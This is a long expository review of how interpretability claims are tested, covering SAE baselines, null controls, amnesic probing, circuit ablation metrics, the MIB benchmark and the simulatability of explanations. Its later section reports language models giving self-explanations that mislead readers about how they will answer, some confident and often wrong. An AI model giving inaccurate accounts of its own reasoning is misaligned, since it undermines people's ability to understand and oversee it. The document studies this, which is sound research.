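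Nobody has a list of the true features for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three versions whose training was restricted. The first had a frozen decoder, so its feature directions stayed random. The second had a nearly frozen decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The third had a frozen encoder, so the patterns that activated each feature stayed random. The table gives the results for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma.

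| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the most relevant features predict a concept such as sentiment. In the editing test, the researchers copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then output Japan as the country of Paris but still output French as its language. They also had a language model score how well descriptions of features predicted which texts activated them. The main comparison was 0.87 for a baseline against 0.90 for a trained SAE.

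Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. The headline figures for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different baselines, and no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on both. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

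The nearly frozen decoder isn't very random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ in a learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of matching a given true feature exactly, but substantial partial matches are still possible. Their best answer to this objection is a stricter version with a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a learned component of only 0.31 and still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

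The editing comparison is less informative for the other layers. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, so the baselines could hardly score much lower.

The remaining results are still a serious problem for anyone who relies on these metrics. A dictionary of random directions scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.50 for guessing. As with the salmon, the number of candidates partly explains this, because the test picks the best of 73,728 features and some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The gap between SAEs and the random dictionary widens when the probe uses five features, which fits the view that SAE features are meaningful only in groups, but researchers usually label and edit features one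 at a time.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how SAEs are evaluated, not SAEs themselves. They advise anyone who proposes a new design to train all three baselines on the same data and compare the scores on each metric. Such comparisons also depend on how stable the metrics are, which Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines for the SAEBench suite.

### Choosing a null that suits the claim

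Each null removes one possible source of a good result and leaves others in place. An author has to choose a null that removes what the claim is about and as little else as possible.

| Claim | Suitable null |
|---|---|
| The heat-map depends on what the model learned | The same method on a model with random weights |
| The heat-map depends on how texts relate to labels | A model trained on shuffled labels |
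| The probe reads part of speech instead of memorising words | A random tag for each word |
| Later layers add information that the embeddings lack | Trained embeddings followed by random layers |
| An SAE's learned directions matter | An SAE with a frozen decoder |
| This neuron is a special unit of meaning | Random directions in the same layer |

A single experiment may need two controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The first control gave all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do from position alone. The second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position,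 to test whether the probe could tell successes from failures there. Measured against the second control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on, averaging 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. Compared with random sentences, the neurons look meaningful. But the annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions, so the neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary combinations of neurons.

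The patterns also changed with the dataset. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it responded to historical events introduced by a date, and on novels, to people taking things out of bags and pockets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, and each dataset occupies its own region, so it supplies different neighbours. A researcher who used only Quora could have run a careful comparison with random sentences and still published the wrong label for the neuron, so a second dataset is needed to avoid this error.

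### What a null control cannot establish

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows with experiments on SAEs how much can remain uncertain after a test has rejected every null. The researchers labelled each feature with the token whose frequency after the feature's activations was highest relative to its usual frequency, and accepted the label if that ratio was above four. The test rejected all 16 nulls they tried, which were random directions, scrambled features, noisy copies of real features and features that were almost never active.

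They then took the features with the strongest associations and removed each one's contribution to the activations. If a feature helped the model predict its token, removing it should harm that prediction more than others. This happened for 45% of 405 features, compared with only 0.5% of control features with similar activity but different labels. The labels are therefore evidence of what the features do, but the removal test confirmed fewer than half of them.

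The other 55% may still be correct, because the removal test may miss real effects. To find out how often it does, the researchers used positive controls, which are directions constructed to affect a chosen token. In the two smaller model configurations, the test detected 90% of these controls and confirmed 40% of the labelled features. If real features were as easy to detect as the controls, about 44% of the labels (0.40/0.90) would correspond to real effects. Real features are probably harder to detect, so the true share may be higher. In the two larger configurations, removing the positive controls often had the wrong effect, so failing the test there is very weak evidence against a label. A different intervention, which activated features where they were normally inactive, supported 65% of the labels.

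*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* acknowledges that no finite set of nulls can represent every way of being wrong, and that researchers choose the nulls themselves. An author can make a weak test look strict by using only nulls that are easy to reject, such as features that almost never activate. The most useful null is the strongest rival explanation a sceptical reader would propose. For the feature labelled "positive sentiment" in the film-review classifier, this might be a feature that responds to any emotional word, including "awful".

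## Testing claims about a model's internal components

A probe can outperform random-tag and random-network baselines even when the property it detects plays no part in the model's output. To claim that the film-review classifier uses part of speech, a researcher has to change that information inside the model and see what happens to the output.

### Removing a property from the activations

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear probe to predict a property from a model's activations, then removes the directions the probe used from those activations. A new probe can often still predict the property from other directions, so both steps are repeated until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activations.

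Deleting directions can harm a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues use two controls. In the first, they delete the same number of random directions. In the second, they give the model the correct labels for the deleted property and retrain its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property probably explains the damage.

They tried this on BERT's last layer, which normally predicts the word at each position with 94% accuracy when that word is visible in the input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

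| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The start of a phrase is a clear example of information that is present in BERT but apparently unused. A probe identifies it far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, yet deleting it did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. Part of speech does seem to matter, since deleting it reduced accuracy far more than deleting random directions did.

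The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. The researchers deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving only 30, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. When they hid the target word, accuracy was 4.7% after either deletion. By their own rule, there is no evidence that BERT uses the information if a random control does as much damage, but they still conclude that BERT needs it.

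A null result also needs careful interpretation, because the method removes only information that a linear probe can find. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it. A model might therefore still use a property that the researcher believes is gone.

### Ablation and activation patching

Most researchers intervene on components rather than properties. In an ablation, they run the model normally, run it again with one component's activation replaced by an uninformative value, and compare the outputs. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with an example:

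1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component the stored activation.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If altering a component changes the model's answer about where a landmark is, the component probably matters for recalling that location. If the answer stays the same, the component may be irrelevant, or another component may hold the same information.

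To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". This task is known as indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The full model's logit difference averaged 3.56.

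Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. They judged the circuit by three criteria, where $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
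- **Completeness:** the two still match after researchers remove the same components from both, so $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every component $v$ matters, so for some $K$, removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes the circuit's performance noticeably.

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's, so it kept 87% of the performance. Each head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference in some setting. In tests of completeness, the circuit matched the model after random subsets or whole groups of heads were removed. But it failed the hardest test, in which a targeted search found subsets whose removal produced a gap of 3.09 between the two.

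Completeness matters because models have backup components. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's. Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete one.

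Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, a sentence that mentions Mary a second time should confuse the model. Adding a second mention of Mary raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while with an extra mention of John the share was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but the result is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on ablation.

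### A normalised score

The figure of 87% compares the circuit with a logit difference of zero, but a model with everything ablated may still prefer one answer. Many researchers now subtract that baseline. If $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated, then

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 3.3. The circuit then recovers $(3.3-0.5)/(4.0-0.5)=2.8/3.5=0.80$ of the behaviour.

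A score above 1 is not better than a score of 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit, which means the circuit favoured one reading of a sentence much more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, for example, some attention heads lower the logit of the correct name in the IOI task.

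### Choices that move the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated in the same way. The most important choice is probably which value replaces the original activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which deletes everything in it. Mean ablation uses the average over a set of prompts, so it deletes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they share. Resample ablation is another name for patching in the activation from a different prompt, and it also keeps what the two prompts share.

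For indirect object identification (IOI), mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all should use zero ablation instead. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

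They re-scored the IOI circuit to see how much such choices matter:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes (whole components).
- Ablating edges, the connections between components, gave much higher scores than ablating nodes.
- Ablating at every word position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit leaves out.
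- Prompts that open with the repeated name ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") gave higher scores than prompts that open with the other name ("When Mary and John went to the store, John...").

Wang and colleagues described a circuit of edges at particular word positions but tested it by ablating nodes. The version of the test that best matches their description gave a median score well above 100%. If they had seen that score, they might have chosen a different circuit.

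Averages can also hide a poor match. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit appears to recover 100%. On the individual prompts, however, it recovers 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Miller and colleagues found this kind of spread in the IOI circuit, where recovery on a few prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent. They advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

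Even when researchers know a circuit in advance, which edges count as part of it depends on the ablation. In the Tracr transformer that computes the proportion of "x" characters, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Resampling leaves these positions intact because they are the same for every input, so the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys them, which makes the edge look essential. Three search algorithms that used resampling seemed to miss part of the true circuit when they were compared with a reference circuit based on zero ablation. When the reference was also based on resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

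*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, notes that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Researchers should therefore say which ablation they used and why it fits the task, and ideally repeat the test with another ablation.

### Testing a circuit against chance

A score of 0.80 doesn't show whether a random circuit would do as well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops three strict tests and two more lenient ones. The strict tests check whether the circuit outperforms the full model about as often as it underperforms it, whether the rest of the model carries no information about the full model's performance, and whether every edge in the circuit matters more than an edge added at random.

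Two circuits compiled into small transformers passed all three strict tests, which suggests the tests are reasonable. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the one that continues repeated sequences passed two tests and the one that completes programming documentation passed one. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year ("The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19") passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

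The lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. These results are consistent with the failures, because a circuit can be far better than chance and still explain the behaviour incompletely or include unnecessary parts. An author can therefore claim that a circuit is better than chance without claiming that it is complete or has no unnecessary parts.

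Passing a strict test is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the first two tests, a circuit passes when the test detects no difference, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. When researchers search through many candidate circuits, the best score is also partly luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) therefore proposes uncertainty estimates that remain valid while a researcher keeps testing and refining circuits.

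### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) standardizes many of these choices so that methods can be compared. For circuits, Mueller and colleagues selected four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Every prompt is paired with a fixed second prompt that supplies the replacement activations, and the final scores come from a private test set.

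MIB scores a method on a series of circuits of increasing size. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, the two metrics are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If every circuit scored $f=2$, CPR would be 2, which is a good score, but CMD would be 1, which is a poor one. An author who claims to explain what the model does should generally report CMD.

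The best method on average was a version of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Exact patching, which patches every edge instead of estimating the effect, was sometimes much worse. On IOI in one model, its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the EAP version. Mueller and colleagues had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of patching many edges at once.

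Search methods that used patched activations beat those that used mean ablation, which is partly expected because MIB also scores circuits with patched activations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with patching and 0.29 with mean ablation. But in a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, mean ablation was slightly better at ranking the true edges first (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73). This is only one model, but it suggests that a good CMD partly reflects replacing activations the same way in the search and the test.

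Three teams later submitted eight circuit methods to a shared task on MIB. On IOI in GPT-2 small, averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for the best version of EAP. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its method had very low CMD scores on most tasks but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric. The averaging method also had a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. This score and the CPR of 2.43 must come from different circuits, because a CMD near 0 requires faithfulness near 1, while a CPR of 2.43 means that faithfulness averaged 2.43. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) has since reported CPR and CMD scores comparable to EAP's with a different approach.

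### Interchange interventions

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but an author may also want to claim that a model represents a particular variable. MIB's second track tests such claims with interchange interventions. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, proposes that certain features of the model's activations hold one of the algorithm's variables, and replaces both the variable and the features with their values from another input.

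Suppose a researcher claims that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. Running this algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32. The researcher then runs the model on 17 + 25, but sets the features proposed to represent the carry to their values from 30 + 47. An answer of 32 supports the claim, while 42 or 77 counts against it. The score is the proportion of such pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree.

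Mueller and colleagues found little support for this claim. Agreement in the best layer was at most 44% for Gemma-2, which they consider chance level, and 65% for Llama-3.1. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the best layers reached 90% or more for a variable that holds the answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions in the activations to make the swap succeed, usually did best. SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

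In the shared task, a team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised average agreement in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% for the country of a city. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may be able to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. Large probes that memorise their labels raise the same worry, and in both cases an author could address it by running the method on a model with random weights.

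### Patching through an unused pathway

A patch can change the output as predicted even if the model never normally uses the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction $v$ instead of a whole component. If $a$ and $b$ are the component's activations on two inputs, patching from the first into the second gives

$$b' = b + (v\cdot a - v\cdot b)\,v.$$

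Suppose a component of the film-review classifier outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the prediction, but is 0 for every review. So $a=(1,0)$ for a positive review and $b=(-1,0)$ for a negative one. For the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the formula gives $b'=(0,1)$. This changes the second number from 0 to 1, so the prediction changes as if $v$ were the classifier's sentiment direction, although no real review affects the prediction through this component.

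Patching the whole component would reveal the problem, because it would give $(1,0)$ and leave the prediction unchanged. Patching either number alone would also leave the prediction unchanged. An author who claims that a direction carries a concept should run these checks.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to hold the position of a name, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to IOI. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and this direction held up under further tests. So they don't reject DAS, but they think a successful patch needs other supporting evidence.

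In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. If they are right, illusions may be rarer than Makelov and colleagues suggest. But the example with two numbers doesn't depend on training, and it shows that a successful patch alone can't establish what a model normally uses.

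### When several circuits pass

The other deep problem is that different explanations can pass every test an author runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed interchange interventions on the same network.

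A tiny film-review classifier might have two routes. One outputs 1 if the review contains "superb", and the other outputs 1 if it contains "but". The classifier labels the review positive if either route outputs 1. Ablating a route sets its output to 0.

| Routes left active | Both words | Neither word | Only "but" | Only "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Superb" route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
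| "But" route | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every test review has both words or neither, each route alone has a perfect faithfulness score of 1. One author could report that the classifier recognises praise, and another that it relies on "but", on the same evidence. Ablating one route at a time is even more misleading, because the output never changes and so neither route seems to matter.

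A completeness test reveals the missing route. If the researcher removes the "superb" route from both the one-route circuit and the full classifier, the circuit outputs 0 but the classifier still outputs 1. Testing reviews that contain only one of the words also shows that the classifier uses both routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends more targeted interventions when several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour.

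Such a thorough search isn't feasible in larger models. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Results from tiny networks also don't show how often language models have several equally good circuits, although the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that redundancy is a practical problem. Some of these heads copy the name only after an ablation, so an author who finds a second route through ablation should check whether it is active when the model runs normally.

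*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* treats this ambiguity as a threat to falsifiable claims, since nobody can say which candidate is the true cause. But a narrower claim can still be tested. The first author can say that the "superb" route is enough to reproduce the classifier's predictions on reviews with both words or neither, when ablated routes output 0. This remains true after someone finds the "but" route. To call the "superb" route "the circuit" for sentiment, or to say that the classifier ignores "but", the author would need to search for alternatives. The easiest search is to ablate the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives, which would mean there is another route to find. If the behaviour doesn't survive, the author can add that it depends on something in the circuit, though as Joshi and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the circuit is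 unique.

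## Testing whether explanations help people predict or use a model

A circuit can pass an ablation test and still not help a developer predict how the film-review classifier will label the next review. Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict a model's outputs. To test it, researchers ask participants to predict some outputs, show them explanations, and then ask again. If accuracy rises from 62% to 70%, the explanations score eight percentage points. The 70% alone would not show how much the explanations helped, because participants could already predict 62% of outputs without them.

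In forward simulation, participants predict a model's output for an ordinary input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. For example, they might see that a classifier labeled "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" positive, and that the explanation marked "but", "acting" and "superb". They would then predict the label for the same sentence with "adequate" in place of "superb".

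### A test with 32 students

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions on film review excerpts and on personal records from which a model predicted income. They compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor finds a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of one word. Prototype shows the most similar case the model has learned. Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the prediction flips. Composite combines LIME with the other three.

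Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label. They also had to answer every question, because a method whose rules cover few inputs would score too well if participants could skip the inputs it doesn't cover.

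The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two group the same responses in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
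| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only LIME on income records and Prototype in the counterfactual test gave statistically significant gains. Even these results are uncertain, because 20 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance. Some of the gain may also come from practice, since no group repeated the test without explanations. But most estimates have confidence intervals of about ±9 points or more, so several of the other methods may help more than their estimates in the table indicate.

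An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict a model's output. In one example, the model classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered review replaced that word with "teary". Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so participants could not use it to predict how the model would classify the altered review.

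Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Composite explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help participants predict the model's behavior. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly.

### Explanations that give away the answer

When participants predict a model's output, an explanation of that same output may contain the answer. LIME normally displays the predicted probability, and a model might generate the explanation, "This review is positive because the acting is superb." Participants could then predict the output perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

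Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for written explanations. A simulator, either a person or another model, predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the simulator is right about example $i$ with both, and $b_i$ be 1 if it is right with only the input. The score averages the gain within the leaking group ($k=1$) and the non-leaking group ($k=0$), and then gives the two groups equal weight:

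$$\text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}(a_i-b_i),\qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac12(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1).$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations of the film-review classifier leak:

| Explanations | Number | Right from the review alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 25 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −10 points |

The overall gain is 18 points, but the LAS is only 7.5, because the explanations that don't state the answer make predictions worse.

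Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of human explanations leak the answer on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. On e-SNLI, one system's explanations let the simulator predict 99.97% of outputs, but their LAS was 4.3 points, the same as for human explanations. Another system reached 93.7% but had an LAS of −15.8, because its non-leaking explanations misled the simulator. Whether an explanation leaked the answer was the best predictor of a high rating from crowdworkers, and their ratings did not follow LAS.

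The correction is only partial. In the example, a bare "positive" or "negative" would also have produced the 25-point gain in the leaking group. $\text{LAS}_0$ is therefore the cleaner evidence, but when 97% of explanations leak, it is based on only the other 3%. Scores also depend on the simulator. The researchers used a language model, and when three of them did the simulation themselves for 600 examples, their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29).

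### Explanations that models write about themselves

Altering the input largely avoids leakage, since the new question may have a different answer from the original. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to evaluate language models' explanations of their own answers. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it would answer.

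For each explanation, a language model writes new questions, and the researchers keep the set $C^*$ to which the explanation implies an answer. If $h(x')$ is the answer a reader would infer for question $x'$, $f(x')$ the model's actual answer, and $\alpha$ a measure of the similarity of two questions, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf 1[h(x')=f(x')],\qquad \text{generality}=1-\operatorname{mean}_{x'\ne x''}\alpha(x',x'').$$

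If an explanation implies answers for four altered reviews and three of those answers are correct, its precision is 0.75. Its generality is low if the four reviews differ only in an actor's name.

On yes/no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than explanations written afterwards. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02), although agreement between the raters was much higher (about 0.38). Training models to write explanations people like may therefore not improve precision. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers could predict the answers without explanations, so the result doesn't show that the explanations helped.

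Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that baseline and divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

Normalised simulatability gain is the share of missing prediction accuracy that explanations recover. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they close 6 of the 20 missing points, a gain of 30%. The study used records of patients, employees and others to write questions for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The altered inputs came from real records that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answers, and explanations from all 18 models improved their predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%.

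Despite these averages, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said its principle was not to actively intervene. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations draw on its knowledge of itself by replacing them with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The originals did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the replacements kept roughly 88% to 95% of the gain from the originals. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible argument for the answer, which any capable model can write, and only a little from the model's access to its own reasoning.

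Explanations may help people less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the change in accuracy as an improvement, but with 700 questions, a two-point gain could easily be chance, and the rise in confidence looks more important. When language models did the same task, weak predictors gained about 30 points and strong ones 15. The models' yes/no predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, so they are poor stand-ins for people here.

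The method of altering the questions also affected the result. For people, the change ranged from a loss of 2 points on questions GPT-3.5 had written to a gain of 6 points on questions with added background facts. An author should therefore explain why the altered inputs resemble the ones users will care about.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, chose harder cases. They searched models' responses to real users' prompts for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30. Two Qwen models' explanations of such behaviour didn't help any of five other models predict the effect of an edit. Training the Qwen models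 on the results of these investigations made their explanations useful to weak predictors but misleading to strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

This need not contradict Mayne and colleagues. A question about a patient lists a few features, and a model can sensibly identify which ones matter. Few people or models would identify a parameter's name as the cause of an arithmetic mistake. Good results on simple patient records are therefore weak evidence that a model can explain its surprising behaviour, which users most need explained.

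Nearly all these tests use questions with two possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a news article has many possible summaries, so nobody could predict exactly which one a model will write. Chen and colleagues suggest mixing the model's real output with fakes and asking readers to pick out the real one.

### Bugs found and decisions improved

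Predicting a model's outputs is rarely a user's end goal. Task-based tests measure something closer to that goal, such as the number of faults users find or the share of their decisions that are correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these tests application-grounded evaluation when they involve real users doing real work.

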